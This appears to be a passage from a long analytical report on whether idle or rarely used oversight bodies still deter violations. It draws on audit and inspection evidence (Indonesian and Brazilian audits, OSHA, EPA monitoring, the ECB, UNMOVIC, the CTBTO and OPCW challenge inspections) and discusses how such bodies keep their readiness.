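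In villages with the ordinary 4% risk of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing. In villages that expected a certain audit, the figure was about 19%. One version of the analysis gives a reduction of only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but it in effect drops about a quarter of the groups that Olken used in the randomisation. When he adds the culverts and retaining walls, the same method gives a reduction of nine points. His summary, a reduction of about eight points, seems fair.

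The result is especially relevant to idle bodies because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits, when auditors had visited only one randomly chosen village in each subdistrict under threat of audit. Olken found no significant difference between the villages already visited and those still waiting. Apparently the prospect of an audit changed behaviour and the visit itself added little.

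The early visits may have been necessary. The auditors made them to show that the threat was real, and village officials in the same subdistrict talk to each other, so everyone who received the threat could hear of a neighbour who had seen it carried out. No group of villages received the threat without this demonstration, and such a group would provide the best evidence about a body that has never acted.

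Officials still took nearly a fifth of the money when an audit was certain because the chance that the auditors would establish theft (the s in the effective probability of sanction) stayed low. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly missing receipts or purchases that hadn't followed the rules. Such findings could embarrass officials at a village meeting but were not much use to a prosecutor.

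The penalty mattered too. Olken's estimates imply that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. That fits the inspection game, in which a heavier penalty deters more if the inspectors have committed in advance to inspecting, as these auditors had.

One side effect was that officials in the audited villages gave more of the project jobs to their relatives. The auditors checked accounts and construction but not family ties, so some officials may have switched to a kind of favour that the audits didn't cover. Any inspectorate with a narrow checklist faces the same risk.

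Olken also tested a form of fire-alarm oversight. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, in some cases with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, and the forms brought in hundreds of comments per village, but missing spending barely changed on average. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers know whether they have been paid and care about it. They had no effect on missing spending on materials, and materials account for about three-quarters of all spending. Few villagers have a strong enough personal reason to check the depth of the gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, outside the village government's control.

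### Learning from a neighbour's audit

An idle body depends on general deterrence, and Brazil offers some evidence of how this deterrence spreads. Since 2003 the comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it spent federal money. A municipality's chance of selection averages 1.3% per lottery. Over a mayor's term, it ranges from about 9% to 26%, depending on the state.

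Avis and colleagues compared municipalities the lottery had picked before with others it was picking for the first time. The two groups should be alike apart from the earlier audit, and both faced the same odds of another one. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the municipalities that had been audited before. In the 2018 published version, Avis and colleagues also report that an audit makes later legal action 20% more likely. Poor record-keeping and similar administrative failures didn't decline, which suggests that mayors had become more afraid rather than more competent.

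A mayor who has been audited before might have learned to hide corruption better rather than commit less of it, and an audit report could not show the difference. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it. They attribute 72% of the decline in corruption to fear of legal consequences, but that estimate depends on the accuracy of their model of how mayors and voters behave.

Audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities that had local media, which is the more relevant result for an idle body. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. Avis and colleagues found no such effect where there was no local media. They cite a political blog's story from March 2010, when police arrested the mayor of a town called Satubinha for diverting money. After the radio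 announced the arrest, people reportedly saw the mayor of a neighbouring town leaving in a small plane.

Towns with radio stations differ from towns without them in other ways. The result held when the researchers controlled for income, education and urbanisation, but other differences could still explain part of it. The simplest explanation is that audits deter people who hear about them.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found a much larger effect from publicity at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. Employers fined just above the cutoff were probably not very different from those fined just below it, but only those above it appeared in the local news. The paper used this difference to estimate how the press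 releases affected other workplaces. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and there were fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

The estimate rests on cases close to the cutoff and workplaces close to the offender, so a national headline might have much less effect on each reader. An idle body also can't copy the method directly, because each OSHA press release reported an actual inspection that had found a violation and led to a large penalty. But the study suggests that a body with very few cases could deter far more with each one by publicising it well.

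### Days when the monitor is off

Under the US Clean Air Act, many particle monitors collect a sample only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance, so polluters can know when the monitors will be off. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite data from monitored and unmonitored days and found that the air was about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap was larger in cities at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to keep recorded pollution down.

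An average gap of 1.6% is small, and there are two very different ways to read it. A factory that has installed a filter to pass on monitored days probably leaves it running on the others, in which case monitoring one day in six cleans the air on all six. Or the monitoring may do little on any day, apart from some last-minute adjustments. Zou's comparison can't distinguish between these, because it measures the difference between the days and not the level that pollution would reach without any monitors. (Satellites also observe particles in the whole column of air, which is only a proxy for what people breathe at ground level.)

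The lesson for oversight in general is that people can respond very precisely to gaps in attention when they know where the gaps are. If an inspectorate needs three months to assemble a team, anyone who can break the rules and remove the evidence within two has little to fear from it.

### A programme that never bought a bond

The best-known case of a power that changed behaviour without being used comes from outside oversight. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Italy and Spain might default or leave the euro, so they demanded high interest to lend to them. High interest makes a default more likely, so the fear was partly self-fulfilling. On 26 July Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced the terms of Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme that allowed it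 to buy a troubled country's short-term government bonds with no limit fixed in advance, but it never bought any under the programme.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (2016), measured how bond yields moved around the announcements, after allowing for other economic news. Yields on two-year Italian and Spanish government bonds fell by about two percentage points, while French and German yields of the same maturity didn't change. On €100 billion of borrowing, a two-point fall saves a government €2 billion a year in interest. The estimate relies on a few days in the middle of a crisis, when European governments were also setting up a new rescue fund and planning a banking union, so those efforts may have caused some of the fall.

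Why did investors believe a promise that the bank had never kept? They had several good reasons.

- The ECB creates euros, so it couldn't run out of money to buy bonds with.
- It had already bought around €200 billion of government bonds since 2010 under an earlier programme. Outright Monetary Transactions was untested, but buying bonds wasn't.
- If the bank stood by while the currency union broke up, it would lose its own reason to exist. Investors didn't have to trust its goodwill.

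The programme also had a weak point that resembles a trigger, because a country could benefit only after accepting a rescue programme with conditions attached, which no government wants to request. Opponents in Germany also challenged the plan in court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union didn't approve it until June 2015, but neither problem brought the panic back.

An announcement alone can achieve little more than this, and an inspectorate has a harder task. Investors were selling Italian and Spanish bonds mostly because they expected a collapse, so once they believed that the ECB would step in, they no longer had a reason to sell. A company that can save money by skipping a safety test still has that incentive after an inspector promises to act, so the threat has to outweigh the gain every time, for as long as the rule lasts.

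### How much of this applies to a body with no cases?

In every one of these examples, people had already seen the body do something.

| Body | What people had already seen it do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Danish police | Everyday policing | The occupiers arrested the force |
| Oregon State Police | Patrols and speeding tickets | The state laid off 35% of troopers |
| Danish tax agency | Yearly assessments and regular audits | People received a warning letter |
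| Indonesian auditors | Audits of about 4% of projects, then one early visit in each threatened subdistrict | An audit became certain |
| Brazilian comptroller | Repeated audit lotteries | A municipality or its neighbour had an audit |
| US workplace inspectors | Inspections and fines | A press release named an offender |
| US air monitors | A reading every six days | The monitor was on or off |
| European Central Bank | Large bond purchases | The bank promised to buy without a fixed limit |

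The evidence therefore supports fairly well the claim that visible capacity deters. None of these studies tests whether a body that has never acted can deter, but they do establish that a body can influence a person without acting against that person. The Danish letters worked before the audits, the Javanese villages still waiting for an auditor stole about as little as those that had seen one, and Brazilian mayors reacted to what they heard on the radio.

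So an idle body might still deter people through a reputation that it earned earlier, or through the reputation of an active body that it belongs to. Avis and colleagues offer a simple model of how mayors learn about the risk of an audit, which helps show how long that effect might last. Suppose a mayor starts with the belief that there is a 20% chance of an audit in each term, and holds it about as firmly as if it came from ten observations, two of them audits. The mayor then follows five municipalities, including the mayor's own, for two terms and sees no audits. These ten new observations bring the total to two audits in twenty, so the mayor now puts the chance at 10%.

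The same calculation doesn't apply to every inactive body. Brazil's auditors come whether or not anyone has stolen, so a long absence is evidence that they have stopped coming. A body that waits for a violation or a complaint will be inactive whenever there is nothing to report, even if it still works. In theory, then, inactivity should weaken the deterrent effect of patrols much faster than that of alarms. None of these studies compares the two directly.

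Some evidence from Puerto Rico suggests that the effect of audits can fade. Avis and colleagues cite research by Bobonis and others on municipal audit reports released shortly before an election. Corruption fell in the short term, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits. This suggests that the effect of one burst of exposure can be brief even when the auditors are still working.

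The size of the effects is even harder to apply elsewhere than their direction. Researchers can measure a fall in violations only where violations are common. Olken could detect a reduction of eight percentage points because more than a quarter of the money was already missing, and auditors in Brazil found that about 30% of the funds in a sample of reports had been diverted. Where nearly everyone already complies, a threat can prevent far fewer violations. It would be wrong to apply the 8% from Brazil or the 12% from Oregon to a weapons inspectorate.

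The people under oversight also differ in how they judge the risk. Village heads and motorists rely on gossip and what they see on the road. A government or large company can pay lawyers and analysts to study an inspectorate's budget, staff and legal powers, and may take it seriously without seeing it act. Those analysts would also notice if the threat was empty, for example because posts were vacant or a legal power depended on a vote the body would lose.

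A body that has never had a case could copy Olken's auditors, who made a few early visits to convince everyone else that the later ones would happen. The CTBTO's exercise in Namibia may partly serve the same purpose. Governments that follow it can see whether the inspectors are able to find traces of an explosion in a desert, but not whether anyone would ever call on them to do so.

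## What does it take for an idle inspectorate to stay ready?

An inspectorate with nothing to inspect still loses staff, and its equipment still ages. To do a competent job when it is called on, it needs trained people, a legal right of access, working equipment, procedures that the team knows, and current information about the places it may have to search. If each of these independently has a 90% chance of being in order on the day, the chance that all five are in order is only 59%.

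| Part of readiness | How an idle body loses it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | They forget, retire or change jobs | Test them, and call them without notice |
| Legal access | A government withdraws its consent | Look for signed agreements on entry, visas and customs |
| Equipment | It wears out or becomes obsolete | Calibrate it, pack it and ship it somewhere |
| Procedures | The people who understood them leave | Ask a new team to follow the manual |
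| Current information | Sites change while nobody is looking | Find the date of the latest reliable data |

Most of these losses are gradual, and money can usually reverse them. But a government can end an inspectorate's access in a day, and the inspectorate cannot restore it by spending more.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it, with a substantial loss after a year. Skill at mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faded more than skill at physical ones. So an inspector who has been idle for two years can probably still carry a detector across a field, but may be worse at interpreting a faint reading.

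This may overstate the problem for a seismologist on an inspection roster who works in seismology all year, because the job keeps their scientific skills current. But it gives them no practice in sealing samples so that nobody can dispute them later, or in arguing with a hostile official about a locked building.

People also leave. If a roster loses 15% of its members each year and nobody recruits replacements, 44% remain after five years. The inspectorate may not notice the loss until someone calls the people on the roster.

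### Three years outside Iraq

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) is probably the best example of an inspectorate that used its idle years well. The Security Council created it in 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq had refused any further dealings with the previous inspectorate, UNSCOM, amid allegations that UNSCOM gathered intelligence for foreign governments, and Iraq wouldn't admit the new inspectors either.

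In Arms Control Today's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, the arms-control scholar Trevor Findlay describes what UNMOVIC's staff did instead. They worked through the huge amount of information that UNSCOM had collected, chose priority sites and trained a group of inspectors. They also tried to correct UNSCOM's faults. UNSCOM had borrowed inspectors from member governments, but UNMOVIC employed its own as UN civil servants. Its head, Hans Blix, promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. Training covered Iraqi history, politics and culture, because people had accused UNSCOM of cultural insensitivity. The new teams mixed specialists in different weapons, so that a missile expert who saw something odd in a chemical store could ask a chemist.

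On 8 November 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, the Security Council threatened Iraq with enforcement if it didn't comply. UNMOVIC's first inspectors reached Baghdad less than three weeks after getting permission to go, and inspections began two days later. In 111 days, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before. Iraq stalled over surveillance flights and interviews with scientists, but it didn't keep the inspectors out of any site.

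The inspectors found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, but they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. They had begun destroying these when they had to leave. At least 100 questions remained open, many about anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq had declared but couldn't fully account for. The US-led Iraq Survey Group later searched the country for more than six times as long and, as Findlay notes, did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions.

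Good preparation explains only part of this. UNMOVIC also had several advantages, and few idle bodies have even one of them. It inherited files and experience from an inspectorate that had worked in Iraq for most of the 1990s. It had to prepare for only one country, which was facing an invasion. Iraqi oil revenue covered its operating costs, so governments had less reason to resent the cost of three years without an inspection.

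UNMOVIC's record also shows the limits of preparing from a distance. No UN inspector had been in Iraq since December 1998, so inspectors spent most of the first phase finding out what had changed at known sites. They also used these early visits to test whether Iraq would cooperate. They began the second phase, following up leads, only in mid-January, when nearly half of UNMOVIC's 111 days had passed.

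By the end of its inspections, UNMOVIC had only just started to receive aerial images, had not installed equipment for long-term monitoring and had not opened its planned office in Basra, so it reached just seven sites in the southern third of the country. An inspectorate can be ready to start within three weeks and still need many months to finish. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 without waiting for the inspectors to finish. A government that pays for readiness should ask how long inspectors will need both to start and to finish, especially if it expects to make a decision before they are done.

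### Closing an inspectorate that worked

After the invasion UNMOVIC was idle again. Its staff studied satellite images, tried to trace equipment taken out of Iraq, and organised their archives. By Findlay's account, its budget of about $12 million a year paid for 60 people at the New York headquarters and a small local staff in Baghdad. UNMOVIC could call on a roster of 383 experts, 33 of whom already worked in New York. Eleven laboratories around the world had standing arrangements to analyse its samples.

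Findlay wanted the UN to turn UNMOVIC into a permanent body for verifying weapons of mass destruction. No other international organisation verified biological weapons or missiles, so closing UNMOVIC would end that capacity. The new body could investigate when the Security Council or the Secretary-General asked, and in quiet periods it could brief smaller Council members that lacked experts. Governments that wanted to prove their innocence could invite it in. France and Russia also wanted to keep the expertise in some form, while the United States preferred to wind the commission down.

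According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*, the American and British governments argued that the job was finished. They said they had taken all appropriate steps to secure or destroy Iraq's illicit weapons, and cited the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Iraq had ended its programmes before the war. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had never certified this. Demetrius Perricos, then head of UNMOVIC, warned the Council that more than 350 missile engines and over 7,900 items with both civilian and military uses might remain in Iraq, and that armed groups might try to obtain toxic agents.

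The case for closing UNMOVIC seems strong if we consider only Iraq. The warnings were reasonable, but UNMOVIC's mandate was to disarm a government that no longer existed. It had been unable to enter the country for four years and could do little from New York about missile engines.

The case for keeping the team to work elsewhere was better, but it was weak if governments didn't want investigations. Findlay proposed that the new body absorb the Secretary-General's existing mechanism for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons, which he described as "largely moribund". A standing team would have helped if the mechanism was moribund because it had no permanent staff, but if the cause was a lack of demand from governments, a larger body would have had just as little to do.

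The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. A month later, 14 employees remained to sort the archives, on contracts that ran until October. Two days before the vote, UNMOVIC had published a compendium of more than 1,000 pages on the inspections and the lessons from them. Some of those lessons had already reached the permanent organisations that deal with nuclear and chemical weapons.

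The UN kept a good record of the procedures and the old information, but it didn't keep the team together. Most of the documents contained details that could help someone build a weapon, which limited who could read them. No comparable system of international monitoring replaced UNMOVIC in Iraq. Anyone rebuilding it would have had to start where Blix did, with a predecessor's files and nobody yet trained to use them, and he had needed much of three years to get ready.

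### Rehearsing for a treaty that is not in force

The CTBTO's on-site inspection division has been idle for far longer than UNMOVIC was. Its staff began developing a training programme in 1997, but they still can't carry out an inspection because the treaty isn't in force. They therefore train "surrogate inspectors", who stand in for the inspectors that member states would appoint if it were.

About 240 people were on the roster in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). They stay on it only if their governments keep nominating them, they remain physically fit and they refresh their skills. The division enforced the last condition in late 2025 by giving every rostered inspector the status "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed remote tests, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Such tests are a good way to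 find out who still responds and remembers the rules, but they can't show how well somebody would work in the heat after three weeks of bad sleep.

Inspectors need to arrive quickly because some of the evidence disappears. Neutrons from an underground nuclear explosion turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37, a radioactive gas that can seep up to the surface. Half of it decays every 35 days, so less than a tenth is left after four months. The treaty would require inspectors to arrive in the country within six days of a request.

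Yet the 2025 background document lists measuring argon-37 among the division's capability gaps, along with drilling and seismic surveys in which inspectors create their own vibrations. At the end of 2025, a prototype of a new system for measuring the gas was still being designed. The division also had no final operational manual. Member states were still negotiating a draft, and experts did not systematically compare the division's working documents with it until November 2025.

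The organisation is much better prepared when it comes to information, because its sensor network runs all the time. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, analysts used data from 22 stations to narrow the location to 880 square kilometres. For the sixth North Korean test, in 2017, they had data from 189 stations and narrowed it to 109 square kilometres, partly because the explosion was much larger. The treaty allows an inspection to cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, so good sensor data could spare a team most of the search. The data would help much less after an explosion near the sensors' 500-tonne limit.

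### What the exercises have found

The division has held only three full-scale exercises in thirty years, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Smaller exercises and courses take place in between, but an inspector who trained just after the Jordanian exercise had to wait about twelve years for a full-scale one.

In a CTBTO field exercise in Jordan, more than 200 experts spent five weeks searching land beside the Dead Sea. The scenario involved two fictitious countries, and the exercise used 150 tons of equipment (Mackby 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*). The exercise cost roughly $10.3 million, counting what the European Union and nine governments gave in kind (Kimball, *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*).

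John Walker, who led the evaluation, said in a preliminary verdict that "on its own terms, the exercise has been successful" and that it showed improvements on 2008 (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*). Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, went much further, saying the exercise had shown that "it is absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" (IPS, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). A single exercise in one desert can't support that claim, and eleven years later the organisation was still listing gaps in its own capabilities.

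The faults that exercises expose are often mundane. In the mountains above the Dead Sea, steep slopes limited the network of small seismometers that listens for aftershocks, and the earlier rehearsals in Austria and Hungary had not prepared the team for this. A research paper on the 2008 and 2014 exercises by four young specialists recommends better logistics and better integration of data, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*. (It also recommends more publicity, which might help the treaty but wouldn't find a test site.)

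In 2024 the division rehearsed the later stages of an inspection in the Hungarian mountains. It learned lessons about infrastructure, transport, communications, safety, the use of the search techniques and the design of the exercise itself. The division has since acquired two sets of generators and five containers that fit into cargo aircraft. A laboratory can't analyse samples without electricity, and it is much better to discover such problems in an exercise than during a crisis.

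Even a rehearsal depends on legal access, so a friendly government with nothing to hide can delay one. Sri Lanka was due to host the CTBTO's third full-scale exercise in 2025, but its government announced that February that it no longer could. The CTBTO's member states approved negotiations with Namibia in May, and the exercise was delayed by about a year, to 2026.

An external task force helped to prepare the scenario for the 2026 field exercise in Namibia, as Summers describes in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. Floyd told Chernenko that experts from over 60 countries are taking part. One group plays the inspectors, another plays the state under suspicion, and others represent the states that asked for the inspection. The organisers have hidden physical evidence in the landscape. The measurements are partly artificial because there is no nuclear material or explosion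 to measure, as Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) explains. Dry riverbeds and rocky ground make the terrain difficult, and the soil is naturally rich in uranium, so a raised radiation reading may have a natural cause.

By 16 October, inspectors had begun searching about 900 square kilometres for the planted sites (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). The 150 million Namibian dollars in the headline is roughly US$9 million, close to the estimate for Jordan. The exercise runs until 20 November, so as of mid-October there is no assessment of the inspectors' performance.

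### What can an exercise prove?

Africanews reports that the Namibian exercise "will prove whether that capability can deliver when it is needed". It could certainly prove that it can't, because a team that fails to find planted evidence in good conditions, with years to prepare, would very probably fail in worse ones.

Success is much weaker evidence, because an inspectorate that would find the truth only half the time still has a one in eight chance of succeeding in three exercises in a row. Three trials over eighteen years, with different staff and equipment each time, are too few to estimate s, the chance that inspectors establish what happened. Repeated small tests of single tasks, such as finding a buried object or analysing an unlabelled sample, can provide far more data for the same money.

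A planned exercise is also a poor test of speed. The organisation spent four years preparing for the exercise in Jordan, and everyone who went to Namibia knew the dates well in advance. In a real case, the inspectors would have six days to reach the country. The obvious test is to telephone the inspectors on the roster without warning, ask who could be on a plane by the weekend and check whether the equipment is packed. This would cost very little and might be more informative than another month-long exercise in the desert.

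The opponent is harder to simulate. Colleagues can play an obstructive government by copying tricks they already know, such as the delays over flights and interviews in Iraq, but they are unlikely to threaten a witness or think of a concealment method that took a weapons laboratory years to develop. Likewise, the organisers can plant only the evidence they expect a violator to leave behind.

Exercises also risk training inspectors to find something every time. CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action* points out that inspections are also meant to refute unfounded accusations. To test that, the organisers would sometimes have to build a suspicious scenario in which no explosion took place, without telling the inspectors. Uranium-rich ground would be an excellent site for such an exercise.

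The choice of evaluators matters too. The CTBTO's quality-management staff organise the evaluation and mainly use experts nominated by member states from technical and scientific organisations. The evaluators are thus separate from the inspection division, but not from the organisation or the governments that pay for it. This arrangement is reasonable for finding technical faults, as the list of problems from Hungary suggests. It is less reassuring as a test of whether the inspectorate is good enough overall, because nearly everyone involved would like it to pass.

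When CTBTO announced the exercise, Oleg Rozhkov, the director of its inspection division, said it was essential "to review and demonstrate" the division's capabilities. Those two aims are in tension, because a review is most useful when the scenario is hard enough to make the team fail somewhere, whereas a demonstration is meant to impress. About 80 ambassadors, officials and other senior visitors were due in Namibia in late October to watch the teams show their techniques. The organisers could do both by keeping the demonstration for the visitors and setting the hardest problems on other days.

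No exercise can show whether governments would accept the inspectors' findings. CTBTO's *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure* (2023) explains that, under the treaty, the inspectors would gather facts and the head of the organisation would report them, but the Executive Council would make the final assessment of whether an explosion had taken place. The Council's members would be governments, and some might be allies of the accused state.

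## Why do some oversight powers go unused even when they are needed?

Nobody can request an inspection under the test-ban treaty until the treaty takes effect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had no such obstacle since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Any of the convention's 193 members can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another member state. No member had asked for one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

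There is no sign of a request since then. In November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention and accused its forces of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. As the next step, it wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible, which is a different procedure.

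The OPCW as a whole is active, with 200 inspections of chemical plants planned for 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). These are routine visits to plants that governments have declared themselves. A government that wanted to make nerve agent would be unlikely to declare the factory, and the challenge inspection exists for factories like that.

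There have been plenty of violations. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* cites a count of at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, about 98% of which researchers attributed to the government. The attacks continued after Syria joined the convention in 2013.

### How a challenge inspection would work

The convention sets out the procedure in great detail.

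1. A member state sends a request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, on which 41 member governments sit. It names the accused state, the site, the airport or other point of entry, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. As Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains, the requesting state doesn't have to be a victim of the violation.
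2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of its members (31 of the 41) must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.
3. The Director-General sends a team. The accused state learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry.
4. The two sides negotiate the perimeter of the site. If the accused state rejects the requested perimeter, it must propose another within 24 hours of the team's arrival. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's version becomes final.
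5. Inside the perimeter, the state can use "managed access" to protect its national security, for example by removing sensitive papers and equipment before the inspectors come in.
6. The inspectors report what they found, and the Council considers whether the state has broken the convention.

The drafters clearly worried that an accused state's friends would protect it. Unlike a test-ban inspection, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. If eleven governments refuse to vote against a request, it stands. Greengarden counted twelve Council members that would probably have supported a request against Syria.

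The time limits are more generous to the accused. The 12, 24 and 72 hours give it four and a half days between learning which site the inspectors want and having to accept a final perimeter, and travel can add more. An army could move a stack of chlorine cylinders in that time, but it would have more trouble removing the traces from the building, because chlorine reacts with wood, concrete and soil and leaves compounds that can last for years. Greengarden also expects a guilty state to try to shrink the perimeter, or to make it so large that the inspectors don't know where to start.

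### Why nobody asked, even over Syria

In September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council made it even easier to inspect Syria by telling staff to inspect any further site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian programme (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Director-General could decline if an inspection seemed unwarranted or if consultations had settled the matter. The Council had no power to stop an inspection, yet nobody used this right either.

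So fear of a hostile vote in the Council can't be the main explanation. The governments that could have asked were reluctant to do so. Accounts of their motives come mainly from former officials and lawyers and are partly guesswork. That includes the account by Trapp, who advised on the negotiation of the convention and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

A government that requests an inspection may soon face a retaliatory one at one of its own military bases. Greengarden suggests that several governments make the request together, so that no single one attracts the retaliation, and expects the Council to reject a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation seems too optimistic, because any eleven Council members can stop the Council from rejecting a request, whether it is against Syria or the United States. In 2018, 24 states voted against giving the OPCW the job of identifying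 who had used chemical weapons in Syria, although they did not all sit on the Council.

The risk of finding nothing was probably a stronger deterrent. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a site belongs to an illegal programme, and that inspectors would find proof at such a site 40% of the time. The chance of finding proof is 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a public failure. That failure should change few minds, because the site would still be about 84% likely to be illegal. But the accused government would tell everyone that the inspectors had cleared it. Greengarden replies that the convention doesn't limit the number of requests, so the accuser could try again. It could, but after one embarrassment it would struggle to persuade anybody that the second request was serious.

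The power to request a challenge inspection went unused at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year. Syria postponed the first one on security grounds, which gave it more than five weeks' notice. In November 2017 inspectors saw nothing that broke the convention. The following April, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 76 missiles at Barzah. Paul Walker, an arms-control specialist, asked why the United States hadn't requested a challenge inspection if it knew enough about the Syrian sites to bomb them. One possible answer is that an inspection, unlike a missile strike, could have ended in a report that Syria had broken no rules.

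A request for an inspection must also include the information behind it, which might show the accused state how its accuser found out. In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, but it never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, who ran a research programme on chemical and biological weapons, thought the United States might have wanted to protect its sources. Greengarden argues that this mattered less in Syria, because thousands of phone videos showed the attacks. But a video of a gas attack doesn't show where the army kept its gas, so governments would still have needed secret intelligence to choose a site.

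Trapp thinks some governments may also have feared that a failed first attempt would damage the procedure itself. Syria, which was at war and had Russia's support, might have refused to let the inspectors in.

### Easier ways to investigate

Governments could hold back more easily because they had other ways to investigate. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place, and a second team to check Syria's declaration of its weapons. Syria agreed to both. From 2015 a joint UN and OPCW team named those responsible for attacks. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and OPCW members voted the next year to create a replacement.

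These investigations provided much of what a challenge inspection might have, without any government having to lodge a formal accusation. But while the convention sets out rules for challenge inspections, nobody had negotiated rules or standards of proof for the new teams. Trapp points out that this made it easier for Syria and Russia to dismiss the findings as biased.

The substitutes also left a lot undiscovered. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began taking OPCW staff to sites that Syria had never declared. In January 2026, a team visited a military base with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). By May, the OPCW had reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical weapons (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). A challenge inspection at the right place might therefore have found something,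 but it is much less certain that any government knew the right place at the time.

Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons in their war, but both have again chosen a gentler procedure, asking the OPCW for technical help. Three OPCW teams have visited Ukraine at its invitation and confirmed that CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare, was present on the battlefield. Russia made its request in July 2025. The OPCW sent written questions two weeks later, and Russia answered them in September. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* quotes the Russian ambassador still complaining about Ukrainian violations in November 2026.

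A technical assistance visit appeals to an accuser because the inspectors come to the accuser's territory. The accuser can show them the evidence it wants them to see without revealing what it knows about the other side's depots. But because the inspectors don't visit those depots, they can't establish what is in them.

### Use it, or keep it in reserve?

Tucker wanted governments to use challenge inspections before it was too late. He argued that the longer the procedure stayed unused, the more political the first request would become and the more proof people would demand from whoever made it. Greengarden agrees and warns that the power will lose its credibility. Bertha adds that the first challenge inspection would attract enormous attention, which few inspections could live up to.

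On the opposing view, a challenge inspection is a last resort, so a long period without one is a good sign. The text of the convention gives this view some support. In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013), Naidu Gade, a former chief weapons inspector at the OPCW, presents consultation between governments as the first step. China, Iran and Russia have gone further, arguing that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it can request an inspection.

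The European Union disagrees, and its legal argument is stronger. The relevant paragraph begins by saying that it doesn't affect the right to request a challenge inspection. An earlier draft said states "shall" try to clarify their doubts first, but negotiators weakened this to "should, whenever possible".

A better argument for restraint than the legal one is that, as Trapp reports, quiet consultation and technical help settled most problems reasonably well, if slowly, before the Syrian war. Governments may have cooperated partly because they knew a formal challenge was possible, in which case the procedure was useful without anyone invoking it.

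This was a reasonable case for restraint until 2013, but it is much weaker now. As with the regulator in the earlier example, violations that everybody sees and nobody acts on weaken a threat far more than quiet years do. People who want to save challenge inspections for a serious case should be able to describe one, and it is hard to think of a more serious case than repeated gas attacks on civilians by a member state. They can fairly reply that Syria would have been a terrible place for a first attempt, but a government willing to use chemical weapons will rarely cooperate with inspectors.

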